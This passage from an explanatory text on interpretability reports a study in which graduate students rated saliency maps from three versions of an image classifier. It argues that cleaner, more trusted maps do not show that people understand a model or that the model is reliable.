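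Bhusal and colleagues trained three versions of a network and asked 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient saliency maps from each. The students didn't know which version had produced each map. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They also chose the map that was easiest to understand.

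| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students preferred the cleaner maps, and some praised them for matching the object better. But the ordinary network, which they trusted least, was the most accurate of the three on both datasets. The other two networks were much better at resisting tiny changes to an image designed to fool them, so they deserved more trust in that respect, but the students could not have known this from the maps.

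The study measured how understandable the maps seemed, not whether the students could predict what a network would do. So it shows that smoothing can increase trust, but not that it improves understanding. In the husky study, the students' answers about snow could be checked against a known flaw, and lower trust was the right response because the classifier was bad.

A study of trust should therefore include wrong predictions and check whether explanations help people reject them. If trust rises equally for right and wrong predictions, the explanations have only made people less careful. People can also design explanations to mislead, which is another reason not to treat trust as evidence that a model is reliable.
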